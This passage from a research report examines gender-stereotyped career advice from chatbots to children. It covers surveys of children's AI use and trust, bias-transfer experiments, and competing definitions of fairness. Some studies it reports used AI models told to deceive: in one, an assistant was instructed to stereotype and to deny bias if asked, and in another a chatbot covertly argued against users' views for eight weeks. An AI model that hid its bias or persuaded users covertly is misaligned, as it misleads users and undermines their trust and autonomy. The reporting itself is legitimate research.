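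Of the three Llama 2 models, the medium-sized one was the least biased on all three short tests, but those tests were a poor guide to how it compared in realistic writing. Across three measures for each of three kinds of writing, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, while a model picked at random would be the least biased in three on average. One of the two was in bedtime stories.

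Bias in one kind of realistic writing also did not reliably predict bias in another. These results come from a few old models, so the exact findings may not hold for current ones. A company that wants to know whether its model's bedtime stories treat girls and boys alike would do better to have the model write a few thousand of them and check those than to rely on its score on a bias test about physicians and secretaries.

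## What children ask chatbots and how far they believe the answers

A chatbot's answers about work can affect a child only if she comes across them and takes them seriously. Surveys show fairly well how many children use chatbots, but they give much less detail on how many ask about jobs. Whether children believe the answers is harder to measure, partly because a child can trust a chatbot on one subject and not on another.

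### How many children use AI

UNICEF's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026) has the broadest data. It covers about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each of ten countries, including Brazil, Jordan, Pakistan and Serbia. Between 18% and 50% of the children had used AI, depending on the country, or at least 20 million children in total. An estimated 13 million had used it for homework. On average, 38% of girls and 39% of boys had used AI, compared with 12% of parents.

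In a June statement, UNICEF (2026) said that more than 2 million children, "or 1 in 10", turn to AI for advice on things that worry them. That figure covers only children who use AI. Among all the children surveyed, the share is about one in 25 (11% of the 38% who use AI). The surveys ended in early 2025, so the share is probably higher now.

British estimates of children's AI use vary with the question asked. *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, puts AI use at 56% of children aged 8 to 17. *Me, myself and AI* (2025), from the online safety organisation Internet Matters, found that 64% of those aged 9 to 17 used chatbots. Nominet's *Safer Internet Day 2026 Report* (2026) gives 97% for ages 8 to 17, but for AI "in some form", which could include children who have only seen the summaries above search results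 and never asked a chatbot anything.

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of US teenagers aged 13 to 17 used chatbots in autumn 2025. Teenagers had used them to find information (57%), get help with schoolwork (54%) and seek emotional support or advice (12%). Girls and boys used them at similar rates and mostly for the same things. If chatbots affect girls' and boys' job ideas differently, it is unlikely to be because more of one group use them.

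### Questions about the future

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a March 2026 survey of 1,204 American children, comes closest to measuring how many children ask AI about work. It asked those who used AI whether they had ever used it for advice on decisions about their future or goals. The last column of the table converts their answers into a share of all children of that age.

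| Age | Have used chatbots (%) | Use AI daily (%) | Have asked AI for advice on their future or goals (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 9–12 | 58 | 17 | 29 |
| 13–15 | 71 | 28 | 48 |
| 16–17 | 77 | 30 | 59 |

Among the children who used AI, 52% of boys and 46% of girls had asked for this kind of advice, a difference that could be due to chance.

These numbers are an upper limit on how many children sought career advice, because "future or goals" also covers goals such as getting into the school football team. Only about 15% of AI users sought advice about their future or goals at least once a week, and 19% did so less than once a month. A child who asks a chatbot twice a year gets far fewer messages about work from its answers than a child who hears a bedtime story every night gets from the stories.

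Children also prefer to ask people. When Common Sense Media asked where they would go first for advice about their future, 75% said a trusted adult, 14% a friend and 5% a chatbot. For schoolwork, 23% would ask a chatbot first. Many children who have asked AI about their future must therefore be using it for a second opinion, or for questions they don't want to bother an adult with.

### Careers advice for older teenagers

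Surveys about careers advice mostly cover people close to leaving school or older. Prospects Luminate's *Careers advice and confidence* (2026) reports where British A-level students, mostly aged 16 to 18, looked for this advice in 2025 and how many users of each source found it helpful.

| Source | Sought advice there (%) | Found it very or fairly helpful (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Teachers and lecturers | 64 | 88 |
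| Family | 56 | 81 |
| Careers websites | 54 | 89 |
| Careers professionals | 41 | 84 |
| Social media or forums | 37 | 79 |
| Friends | 36 | 66 |
| AI tools | 26 | 83 |
| Industry professionals | 19 | 94 |

Students used AI less than most other sources but found it about as helpful as careers professionals. Their ratings don't show whether the advice was fair, since a student may find a biased list helpful.

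Some students may be using AI for careers advice they don't get from their school or college. More than a third hadn't used their school or college careers service, and 27% of those didn't know it existed.

Teenagers also use AI to choose courses, and those choices affect which careers are open to them. *The Role of AI in Student Decision Making* (2026), by UCAS, which handles British university applications, draws on a survey of more than 4,000 applicants, prospective applicants and first-year students. Of those who used AI, 48% had used it to explore higher education. Careers and pathways were the fourth most common topic, after course information, recommendations and entry requirements. One girl of 16 or 17 had asked, "Based on everything you know about me, where should I apply for university?" A chatbot that stores earlier conversations may have a record of her sex as well as her grades,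 and could base its answer on both.

Other surveys give similar figures for young adults. CDI's *A fifth of graduates use AI tools for 'careers advice'* reports on a 2025 survey in which nearly a fifth of more than 4,000 students and graduates had used AI for careers advice. The accountancy firm BDO surveyed 2,000 people aged 18 to 25 for *Young people turn to AI & social media for career advice* (2026) and found that 29% used AI tools to inform career decisions.

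There is less evidence about younger teenagers. Educate Magazine's *BBC Bitesize offers solution to teens' AI career fears* reports that two-thirds of those surveyed at ages 13 to 16 would use AI to help them get a job. But this is only what they intend to do, and the help could be with writing a CV for a job they have already chosen. For children under 16, Common Sense Media's broad question about the future remains the best guide to what they actually do.

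### Advice comes later than the first job ideas

In Gottfredson's theory, children begin between ages 6 and 8 to rule out jobs as wrong for their sex. Ofcom's figures start at age 8, Common Sense Media's at 9 and UNICEF's at 12, so they miss most or all of that stage. Research on the youngest users is only beginning. Common Sense Media's regular study of children up to age 8 first covered AI in 2025, according to Axios' *Study zeroes in on AI's youngest users* (2025). A survey of children's own use would also miss cases where a parent uses the chatbot for the child, such as a father asking for a bedtime story for his five-year-old daughter.

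If the theory's timetable is right, most requests for advice come after children have ruled out many jobs. Ida asks her question early, at 10. Americans aged 16 or 17 are twice as likely as those aged 9 to 12 to have asked AI about their future.

But advice in the mid-teens can still matter. Students in Leung's study remembered considering a widening range of jobs until about 16 or 17, and many 15-year-olds can't name a job they expect to have. A 16-year-old may also be choosing subjects or a course, so a single chatbot answer could have practical consequences that it wouldn't have for a 10-year-old.

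Younger children are more likely to come across ideas about work while using AI for something else. Among American AI users aged 9 to 12, 74% had used it for schoolwork and 74% to create things such as pictures, stories or music. Homework can contain these ideas just as stories can. For example, a maths problem might be about a male engineer.

### Robots and the pull of a wrong answer

Psychologists studied children's trust in machines before ChatGPT existed. Vollmer and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, asked children aged seven to nine to judge which lines were the same length. The children got 87% right when alone, but 75% when three small robots sat with them and gave wrong answers. About three-quarters of the children's wrong answers matched the robots'. Adults did not follow the robots in the same way.

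This shows that machines can influence what children say, but not necessarily what they believe. The children could see the lines, so some may have known the right answer and gone along with the group anyway. A chatbot on a phone puts less social pressure on a child than a group does. But a child who asks a chatbot what she could be when she grows up has nothing in front of her to check the answer against.

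Later experiments have tested belief more directly by having a person and a robot each give children information to see which one they trust. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) cites two with different results. In one, children trusted a robot over a human. In the other, younger children trusted an inaccurate person more than an inaccurate robot, but older children did not. So young children don't believe everything a machine tells them, and their preference for people over machines can change with age. We can't tell from either result how a teenager would treat a chatbot's opinion of her talents.

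### What children notice

Many children overestimate how reliable AI is. In Common Sense Media's survey, 42% thought that AI can tell true things from false ones, 23% didn't know and 35% said it can't, which the researchers counted as the correct answer. That scoring is a little strict, because current models recognise many false statements, though not reliably. Children who said they knew a lot about AI did hardly better, with 37% answering correctly. Boys were more likely than girls to say they knew a lot (25% compared with 15%), but no more likely to answer correctly.

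According to Ofcom, 40% of AI users aged 13 to 17 would trust a news article written by AI at least as much as one written by a person, while 43% would trust it less.

Children spot a chatbot's mistakes more easily when they know the subject. Dangol, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AI just keeps guessing*, describe earlier research in which children who knew a lot about Pokémon or Star Wars easily caught ChatGPT's errors. On unfamiliar subjects, children tended to trust it too much, particularly when the answer was neatly laid out. Some trusted its incorrect solution to a multiplication problem because the steps looked logical.

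Dangol and colleagues made an AI model's errors easier to see by using puzzles made of coloured squares. In their study, 21 children aged 6 to 11 solved a puzzle, watched the model try it, and compared its solution with its explanation. Even children who couldn't yet read fluently quickly spotted wrong solutions, and they were surprised and amused when the model failed at something they found easy. The results are encouraging about what children can learn to notice, but the study was small and the puzzles were very visual, so it doesn't show how often children notice mistakes in ordinary chats.

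Bias is even harder to notice than a wrong answer to one of the puzzles, because a list of ten jobs can be biased without containing a single error. Ida may know enough about animals to correct a chatbot that calls a dolphin a fish. Teaching children to check such facts is worthwhile, but it won't help them recognise a biased list.

For *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), students aged 10 to 18 built their own chatbots and explained what made one trustworthy. At least some of them seemed to judge this by whether the chatbot did what it was for, not by whether its answers were correct. A careers chatbot that produces ten jobs would meet that standard, whether or not its answers were accurate. The older and younger students had different criteria, but they also worked in different settings, so the researchers couldn't tell whether age was the cause.

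### Trust in facts and trust in advice

People seem to trust chatbots more for facts than for personal advice, though the clearest comparison is of adults. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults and found that 63% to 70% trusted chatbots at least somewhat on subjects such as health, elections and the law, compared with 38% on personal relationships.

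Older teenagers and students make a similar distinction. Among the AI users in the UCAS survey, 57% trusted AI for helpful information, but only 10% trusted it to make important decisions. Experience may have made them cautious, since 73% said they had received incorrect information from it. Among those who had used AI to explore their options, 48% said a bad open day would make them drop a university from their shortlist, while 8% said a negative response from AI would.

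Younger users may be less wary. Internet Matters found that 23% of British children who used chatbots had sought advice from them, on topics ranging from clothes to mental health. Of all users, 40% had no concerns about following a chatbot's advice, and 36% weren't sure whether they should be concerned. Among users with special educational needs or a health condition that requires professional help, 50% had no concerns. But the children surveyed were aged 9 to 17, and Internet Matters asked a different question from UCAS, so the difference may not be due to age.

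Children's behaviour may also differ from what they say about trusting chatbots. A boy who says he would never let a chatbot choose his career might still look up only the jobs on its list. He would make the decision himself, as the UCAS respondents wanted to, but from options the chatbot had selected.

Careers questions also mix facts with advice. Ida can check how long it takes to train as a vet, but whether she would make a good one is a judgement. If a chatbot describes the training correctly and then suggests veterinary nursing instead, she may trust the suggestion because the facts before it were correct. Surveys with separate questions about facts and advice can't detect this effect. Researchers could test for it in an experiment by giving children the same suggestion with and without accurate facts and comparing how many accept it.

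## Whether stereotyped AI output changes what people think and write

A girl can trust a chatbot's list of jobs and still want the same job as before. To find out whether stereotyped output changes people, researchers have to compare those who saw it with similar people who didn't. Several teams have done this with adults, looking for bias transfer, in which a stereotype passes from AI output into what a person writes or believes. Most of the evidence on gender stereotypes is about writing, because writing is easier to measure than belief.

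### Career plans written with a biased assistant

*Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to careers advice. In it, 123 university students (average age 23) each wrote a career plan of at least 200 words for an invented graduate. The plan had to name the one career that best suited the graduate and describe the graduate's strengths.

The researchers wrote four biographies, each with a male and a female version that differed only in the name and pronouns. Every biography mixed two experiences that showed agency with two that showed communion. One graduate, for example, had built a working circuit alone and started a photography business, but had also helped flood victims and counselled new students.

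The experiment randomly assigned students to write without AI, with a neutral assistant or with a biased one. Both assistants were Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with different hidden instructions. The neutral assistant was told to consider only the graduate's experiences, skills and interests, and not to suggest stereotypical jobs. The biased assistant's instructions described men as naturally driven and women as naturally warm. It was told to suggest male-stereotyped jobs for men and female-stereotyped jobs for women, and to deny any bias if a student asked.

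The main measure for jobs is the stereotype congruence rate, the share of texts that recommend a job typical of the described person's gender. Hossain and colleagues called a job typical of a gender if that gender made up more than 60% of the job's American workforce. Texts that recommend a more balanced job count in the total but never as a match. The table also shows agency, measured as the share of sentences that a program classed as agentic and not communal.

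| Help with writing | Essays with a gender-typical job | Congruence rate (%) | Agentic sentences about men (%) | Agentic sentences about women (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 18 of 40 | 45 | 75 | 63 |
| Neutral assistant | 16 of 41 | 39 | 68 | 64 |
| Biased assistant | 30 of 42 | 71 | 72 | 48 |

With the biased assistant, 30 of 42 essays (71%) matched the stereotype, compared with 16 of 41 (39%) with the neutral assistant, so a match was about 1.8 times as likely. The odds of a match were 2.5 (30 ÷ 12) with the biased assistant and 0.64 (16 ÷ 25) with the neutral one, which gives an odds ratio of 3.9. In their discussion, Hossain and colleagues wrongly treat this odds ratio as meaning that a stereotypical job was nearly four times as likely.

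The comparison with students who had no AI is more useful for judging what a biased chatbot adds. Its odds ratio is 3.1, and the evidence is weaker (p = 0.024). This p-value would just miss the stricter threshold researchers often use when making three comparisons. Still, the biased group had the highest rate whether the cut-off for a typical job was 55%, 60% or 65%.

Some of the job labels are questionable. The researchers matched "politician" to the official category of social and community service managers, which made it a female-typed job. They also applied American workforce figures to students in another country, because that country publishes no figures as detailed. Random assignment protects the comparison between groups from most of these problems, but the exact rates depend on the labels.

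### The change was mostly in essays about women

The biased assistant lowered the share of agentic sentences about women to 48%, clearly below both other groups. In essays about men, the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. The biased assistant also changed job recommendations more for women than for men. Essays about women recommended a female-typed job 15% of the time with the neutral assistant and 70% with the biased one. In essays about men, the share recommending a male-typed job rose from 62% to 74%.

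This asymmetry was already in the model's own writing. Before involving any students, Hossain and colleagues had each assistant write 800 career plans. The biased instructions cut the share of sentences about women that were agentic from 59% to 29%, but the share for men barely changed, at 61% and 63%. This is probably because the model already wrote about everyone roughly as it was instructed to write about men.

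The neutral assistant's results support this explanation. Students who used it gave male-typed jobs to 62% of the men and 60% of the women. When the model wrote alone with the neutral instructions, it recommended male-typed jobs for 67.5% of both men and women, and female-typed jobs for only 3 of 400 men and 11 of 400 women.

A low congruence rate can therefore hide a default towards male-typed jobs. If an assistant recommended engineering to everybody, and half of the people were women, its rate would be 50%, because only the men would match. The neutral group's 39% came from 13 matches among 21 men and 3 among 20 women. An assistant like this might suit Ida, who likes maths, but it would be little help to a boy who would make a good nurse. Part of the default may come from the biographies, which include designing a circuit and winning a programming contest.

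Hossain and colleagues suggest that a carefully set up assistant may reduce the stereotyping people do on their own. The difference between 39% in the neutral group and 45% without AI is too small to support that. With the 55% cut-off, the neutral group's rate was slightly higher than the rate without AI.

### What the career-plan experiment can't settle

No group used the model in its default form. One assistant was instructed to stereotype and the other not to, so the experiment measures how much of a strong bias carries over into essays, not how much of an ordinary chatbot's bias does. This model had the smallest salary gap of the four in the negotiation audit by Born and colleagues, which suggests that its usual bias is much milder than the one in the experiment.

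In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models instructed to argue for a political side clearly changed people's opinions, while models that simply gave information, with whatever leaning they naturally had, produced no detectable change. Gender bias in job advice may work differently, because a list of jobs could influence people by leaving some out, without making an argument.

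The students were also adults advising an imaginary person in a single session. Someone choosing for a stranger knows only what is in the biography and has little reason to resist a plausible suggestion, whereas Ida, choosing for herself, knows that she hates the sight of blood. But a 23-year-old close to graduating knows far more about jobs than a 10-year-old, so it is hard to say which of them would follow the assistant more closely.

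None of the students who used an assistant reported anything unusual about its suggestions. Those with the biased assistant rated its influence on their choice of career slightly lower than the other assistant users rated theirs (3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.7). This is understandable, because each student wrote about one person and had no second essay to compare. Hossain and colleagues conclude that students can internalise stereotypes without knowing it, but they measured essays, not beliefs. A student could ask the assistant for a draft, edit it and hand it in without thinking much about whether women are suited to caring work.

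### When biased suggestions add nothing

In Baumler and Daumé's *When Stereotypes GTG* (2026), stereotyped word suggestions made no significant difference. The researchers had 414 people write short stories on a phone from openings such as "I went to the doctor yesterday." Most participants saw up to three suggestions for the next word, as on an ordinary phone keyboard. For each story, the suggestions either followed a stereotype, such as making the doctor a "he", or went against it. The table gives the number of male characters per female character.

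| Character | No suggestions | Stereotyped suggestions | Counter-stereotyped suggestions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Detective | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |

The jump for presidents is large, but so few of them were women that a handful of stories can change the ratio a great deal. Counter-stereotyped suggestions had an effect, but men still outnumbered women in all three roles. People were more likely to reject a suggestion that made the detective a woman than one that made the detective a man. Baumler and Daumé estimate that a keyboard would have to suggest a woman 52% of the time for women to make up 26% of the detectives, their actual share in the United States.

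Hossain and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that biased suggestions increase stereotyping, but it did not find that. Both results can still be right. People writing without suggestions already made six doctors male for every female one, so stereotyped suggestions could add little. Students writing career plans alone chose a gender-typical job less than half the time, so there was more room for an increase. A conversation about someone's future also gives a writer more to adopt than a single suggested word does. Baumler and Daumé cite research by Dhillon and colleagues in which paragraph-length suggestions had a particularly strong influence on the opinions people expressed.

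If this explanation holds, stereotyped output should affect people least when they already hold the stereotype firmly and most when they have no fixed idea. It would then affect children's ideas about unfamiliar jobs more than their ideas about firefighting or nursing.

In an older experiment, reported in *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models* (Wambsganss, Su and colleagues, 2023), 231 students reviewed a business plan in German, most of them with suggestions from AI. The reviews written with a language model's help were no more gender-biased than those written without it. But the suggestions weren't measurably biased either, so there was no clear bias for students to pick up. The task, a business case about ski instruction, also gave them little occasion to use gender stereotypes.

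The study also found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, internally made a strong association between male names and careers and between female names and family (1.57 on a scale from −2 to 2). None of this showed in the sentences it offered the students. A stereotype in a model's internal associations therefore may never appear in what users read.

### From writing to belief

People can write things they don't believe, but writing may also change their beliefs. Hossain and colleagues describe a 2026 study, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, in which a writing assistant with a slant on social issues shifted its users' attitudes, and most users didn't notice.

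In another experiment, Williams-Ceci's group asked whether a human-like chatbot could trigger social identity threat, the feeling that one's group is under attack or looked down on. *Stereo-Typing* (Williams-Ceci, Zalmanson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a chatbot with a typing animation increased women's belief that men outperform them in mathematics, a belief that matters for careers. The increase was linked to how human the chatbot seemed.

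A typing animation contains no information about mathematics and wouldn't appear in a transcript of the chat, so a parent who read the transcript would miss the cause. The conference abstract doesn't give the size of the effect. With 990 participants in two equal groups, a difference as small as about 0.2 standard deviations would be enough to produce the reported significance (p < 0.001). The study is worth repeating with teenage girls, but the finding is reported in too little detail to be strong evidence yet.

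People may also resist a chatbot's arguments less than a person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a question such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's opinion, but some participants thought they were talking to a human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in the pilot studies thought an AI's position was fixed, which would make arguing with it pointless. They were probably wrong, since ChatGPT readily shifted to Wössner's view of gendered language.

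Being convinced doesn't always change what people do. In Cheung's *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations didn't differ between the groups. Surveys of how much children trust chatbots could similarly overstate how much chatbots change what children do.

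Baumler and Daumé describe several experiments on AI recommendations for careers and university subjects in which participants generally preferred the gender-biased suggestions to the corrected ones. In one, by Krause and colleagues, this preference was stronger among women. The biased suggestions may simply fit interests people already have. Still, the preference means a company can't rely on user complaints to find out that its careers advice is biased.

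### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

The usual worry is that years of small hints, rather than one conversation, will change children. The best test of gradual influence so far is Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, which studied 3,160 people's views on an economic policy. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of the policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

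Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Someone exactly in the middle of the range of opinion would move past about 1% of the other people after the quiet persuasion, and past about 14% after the open conversation.

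These results count against the idea that a slanted chatbot gradually changes people's views. One possible reason is that people seldom talk to a chatbot about economic policy, so users of the slanted version rarely saw its slant. The same would apply to jobs, since most American children who have asked AI about their future do so less than once a week. However, stories and homework could add many more hints about jobs.

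Most of the open conversation's 21-point effect might be gone within a month. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a set of experiments on British political issues, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, so a chat about jobs could have more influence than a static list.

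The effect of repeated messages depends heavily on how much of each shift lasts beyond the first month. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a child gets one stereotyped message a month for five years. Each shifts her view by 1 point, and 40% of the shift remains a month later. If the rest keeps fading at the same rate, the total never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 points. If the remaining 40% is permanent, the total reaches about 25 points. A one-month follow-up would give the same result in both cases, so only longer studies can show whether the cumulative effect is harmless or serious.

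### Why children's job ideas might respond differently

Adults usually have an opinion about an economic policy, and some reasons for it, before they read about it, but a 10-year-old who has never heard of an ecologist has no earlier view to weigh against the first thing she reads about the job. In the closed-folder experiments, one sentence about what girls like changed girls' interest two to three times as much, in standard deviations, as the open conversation changed political opinion. Children also copied wrong answers from a group of robots, while adults resisted them. In Vahedian Movahed and Martin's *Ask Me Anything* (2025), most of the 63 pupils trusted a chatbot's answers, though some tested it first.

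Stories can affect children's own plans as well as their general beliefs. *Do storybooks really break children's gender stereotypes?* describes a study by Nhundu in which Zimbabwean girls who read about women in non-traditional careers became more likely to choose such careers. Stories with the opposite message could presumably make girls less likely to choose them, but a review of role models, *Does Exposure to Counterstereotypical Role Models Influence Girls’ and Women’s Gender Stereotypes*, mainly covers examples that contradict stereotypes. The keyboard experiment gives reason not to assume that the effect is the same size in both directions.

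There is also good reason to expect less change in children. The quiet political chatbot argued against what people believed, while a stereotyped job list mostly repeats what children have already picked up from relatives, classmates and television. If the list only keeps a boy's earlier decisions in place, a study that measures change in his answers will find none.

Children's plans also change often, as the study in North East England found, so a chatbot's small effect on them could easily disappear unless it came just as a child was choosing school subjects.

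Children probably respond more than adults to stereotyped AI output when the job is new to them, and less when they already have a firm idea of who does it. This is a guess based on related evidence and needs to be tested with children.

### No direct test with children

No published experiment appears to have exposed children to stereotyped AI output and then measured which jobs they wanted. The claim that chatbots narrow children's aspirations is therefore an inference. *Evaluation of Large Language Models*, for example, measured ChatGPT's lists but not children's educational choices, and says only that the lists "could have negative consequences" for those choices.

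The closest studies don't directly test whether stereotyped AI output changes children's career aspirations. *Gender Differences in AI Literacy Workshop Outcomes and Deepfake Engagement* (2026) measured students' interest in careers before and after a workshop about AI. Female students became more interested in working in AI (d = 0.52) and computer science (d = 0.47), while male students' interest hardly changed. But the workshop taught students about AI and didn't expose them to stereotyped answers. *More than Just Child’s Play?* describes an experiment on how an internet game about appearance affects young girls' career aspirations, but the experiment didn't involve AI.

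Ethics may partly explain the gap. To avoid harming students in a real classroom, Wambsganss and colleagues recruited online the students who would use language models, even though these were adults reviewing a business plan. Few schools would let a researcher tell eight-year-olds that engineering is for boys. A study could avoid this problem by comparing a chatbot that children already use with a version that ignores the child's gender, so that no child would see anything worse than they could at home.

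Sample size is a harder problem. A simple experiment needs about 16 ÷ d² children in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. If AI output had as much effect as paired job titles had on German girls' confidence (d = 0.42), the study would need about 90 children per group. If it had as little effect as eight weeks of quiet political persuasion (d = 0.034), the study would need nearly 14,000 per group. Asking the children about jobs beforehand would reduce both numbers. A school-sized experiment could therefore detect or rule out a large immediate effect, but even a study of several thousand children could miss a small, slow one.

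## What a fair answer to a child would be, and how to get one

Audits of chatbots mostly assume that a girl and a boy who ask the same question should get the same answer. Under other ideas of fairness, a chatbot could follow the child's stated interests, widen the list of jobs whatever the child says, or offer examples that counter stereotypes. These standards sometimes conflict, so a developer has to choose among them before trying to improve a chatbot's advice.

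Suppose a nine-year-old called Nell tells a chatbot that she is a girl who likes drawing and animals, and asks what she could be. For each standard, the table gives a good answer and a poor answer that both meet it.

| Standard | A good answer | A poor answer that also meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore gender | Vet, illustrator, animator and zookeeper, for her and for a boy | Footballer, pilot and soldier, for her and for a boy |
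| Follow the child's interests | Vet, illustrator, animator and zookeeper | Dog groomer and art teacher for her, zoologist and game artist for a boy |
| Widen the list | The same four, plus landscape architect, baker and electrician | Forty jobs in alphabetical order |
| Offer counter-stereotypes | Vet, illustrator, and an engineer who makes artificial legs for dogs | Engineer, programmer and pilot, with nothing about drawing or animals |

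### Ignoring gender

Nell has told the chatbot what she likes, and her sex adds very little to that. If the chatbot ignores her sex, it avoids unfair differences such as those Born and colleagues found between the salaries and working conditions that models recommended to women and men. Ignoring sex is also the easiest standard to test, because a matched-prompt audit is enough.

Gender does matter to some questions, though. If Nell asks whether girls can be zookeepers, she needs an answer about girls. Ignoring gender can also make answers duller. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), a study of ChatGPT, reports that prompts mentioning gender drew richer answers than neutral prompts. But the answers linked men with careers and assertiveness, and women with growth and emotions, so a duller list of jobs may still be better.

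A more serious problem is that a model may infer a user's gender without being told. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) describes scripted conversations between three small open models and simulated users, some of whom never stated their gender but brought up stereotypically female or male topics. In two of the models, both kinds of topic clearly shifted the internal representation of the user towards the matching gender. Yet when users asked the models outright what their gender was, at most 2% of the answers named the gender that matched the topics. Nell's parents therefore couldn't rely on asking the chatbot what gender it had inferred.

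The researchers then tried to push the models' internal numbers towards "no information" about the user. This mostly failed, and the models' advice and stories mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Pushing the numbers towards a gender the user had stated worked much better. Larger models may behave differently, but a developer can't assume that deleting the word "girl" from Nell's question is enough.

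When a child talks to a chatbot, her voice can signal her gender. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), a study of models that process speech, finds that models that stereotyped less also tended to adapt less to the speaker's gender when the task called for it. A developer who trains a model to ignore gender may therefore make it worse at answering the question about girls and zookeepers.

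### Following the child's interests

A good careers adviser would start with Nell's interest in drawing and animals. This treats her as an individual and leaves less room for stereotypes, since a hobby or favourite subject dominated ChatGPT's lists when the Danish team added one. But a chatbot can follow children's interests closely and still send girls and boys towards different jobs, because dog groomer and zoologist both fit an interest in animals.

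Interests at nine are also a weak guide to the future, since children's plans change often. If Nell has learned that machines are for boys, she may not mention machines.

People who advise children worry about fixing on an interest too early. For *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 American educators, including teachers, a school counsellor and homeschooling parents, about using AI to help pupils explore careers. One school district leader wanted young children to explore and reflect without anyone "pigeonholing" them. A homeschooling father had noticed his son's lasting interest in technical activities but didn't tell the boy he would become an engineer. The father found a demonstration of an AI careers tool "very direct" because it already discussed careers.

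### Widening the list

Children can't ask about jobs they have never heard of. Some of the educators said pupils often knew only the jobs they saw in their families, schools and neighbourhoods. One hoped AI would suggest jobs that neither the pupil nor the adults around them could name. A chatbot should be good at this, because its training text covers far more occupations than any teacher knows.

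A list of jobs can look more varied than it is. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues, 2025) sorted the jobs that models recommended into 22 categories from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Vet, illustrator, animator and zookeeper fall into only three of these: health care, the arts and personal services. Adding landscape architect, baker and electrician brings the total to six.

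Two or three unexpected jobs are probably enough, if the chatbot gives a reason for each. Nell may reasonably wonder what electricians have to do with her question, so it could explain that an aquarium needs them to keep the pumps running. A very long list wouldn't help her much, and if the chatbot ignores what she said, she has little reason to tell it anything else.

No published trial appears to have measured whether AI careers guidance widens the range of jobs young people consider. The educators gave informed opinions, but they all worked in one city and were discussing a video and their own sketches, not a product their pupils had used. A trial would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask children which of 50 jobs they could imagine doing, give half of them a chatbot that adds unfamiliar jobs and the other half an ordinary one, and repeat the question some months later.

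### Counter-stereotypes and the value of care work

A chatbot that treats girls and boys alike does nothing about what they have learned elsewhere. If Gottfredson is right, Nell has already ruled out some jobs as boys' jobs. The engineer who makes artificial legs for dogs gives her a reason to reconsider one of them. The experiments with paired job titles suggest that such examples can raise girls' confidence.

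Critics can object that this replaces one kind of steering with another. Nell asked about drawing and animals, but adults, some of them worried about a shortage of engineers, want her to think about engineering. A chatbot that keeps nudging girls away from nursing and childcare also implies that these are lesser jobs, which would be a bad lesson for any child and insulting to one whose mother is a nurse.

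One reply is that no list is free of adult preferences. A list with dog groomer and art teacher but no engineer reflects what adults have done and written in the past, even if nobody at the company chose it. A better reply is that a chatbot can counter stereotypes about both boys and girls. If it suggests nursery teaching to boys as readily as engineering to girls, it isn't treating either job as superior. Very few men teach young children, so boys need counter-stereotypical examples at least as much as girls. The objection still holds against a chatbot that pushes only girls, and only towards jobs that governments and employers want to fill.

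A chatbot can also offer counter-stereotypes without using the child's gender. If it suggests both veterinary nurse and maker of artificial legs to every child who likes animals, Nell and a boy get the same list, which includes a job people associate with the other sex for each of them. Such a list, with a couple of unexpected jobs added, seems a better first answer to a nine-year-old than any of the four standards would give alone. It does less to offset what girls in particular have heard, but the chatbot doesn't have to treat Nell as a typical girl.

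### Fairness instructions

The easiest way to change a chatbot's advice is to add a sentence to its system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives the model. In the career-plan experiment, about two in five essays still recommended a stereotypical job when the assistant had neutral instructions, and the model tended to recommend men's jobs to everyone.

In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) tested three fairness instructions on job recommendations. For each of 300 people, they gave three small models ten jobs from the person's history on a recruitment site and asked for five more. The request referred to the person as "this user", "her", "him" or "them". The researchers then measured how much each pronoun's list overlapped with the list for "this user". The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the pronoun with the most overlap and the one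 with the least, so lower numbers are fairer.

| Instruction | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 6.1 | 7.7 | 10.6 |
| You are an unbiased recommender | 16.7 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Reflect on possible biases | 17.3 | 12.1 | 12.9 |
| Be fair with regard to gender | 18.0 | 2.7 | 8.0 |

In seven of nine comparisons, the model did worse with an instruction than without one. Telling the model to be fair about gender cut the gap by about two-thirds in Llama 3.1 but nearly tripled it in Gemma 2. The paper's headline improvement of up to 74% is for age, not gender.

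The measure can also make very different lists look perfectly fair. If the lists for "her" and "him" each shared half their jobs with the neutral list but none with each other, the two would get the same score.

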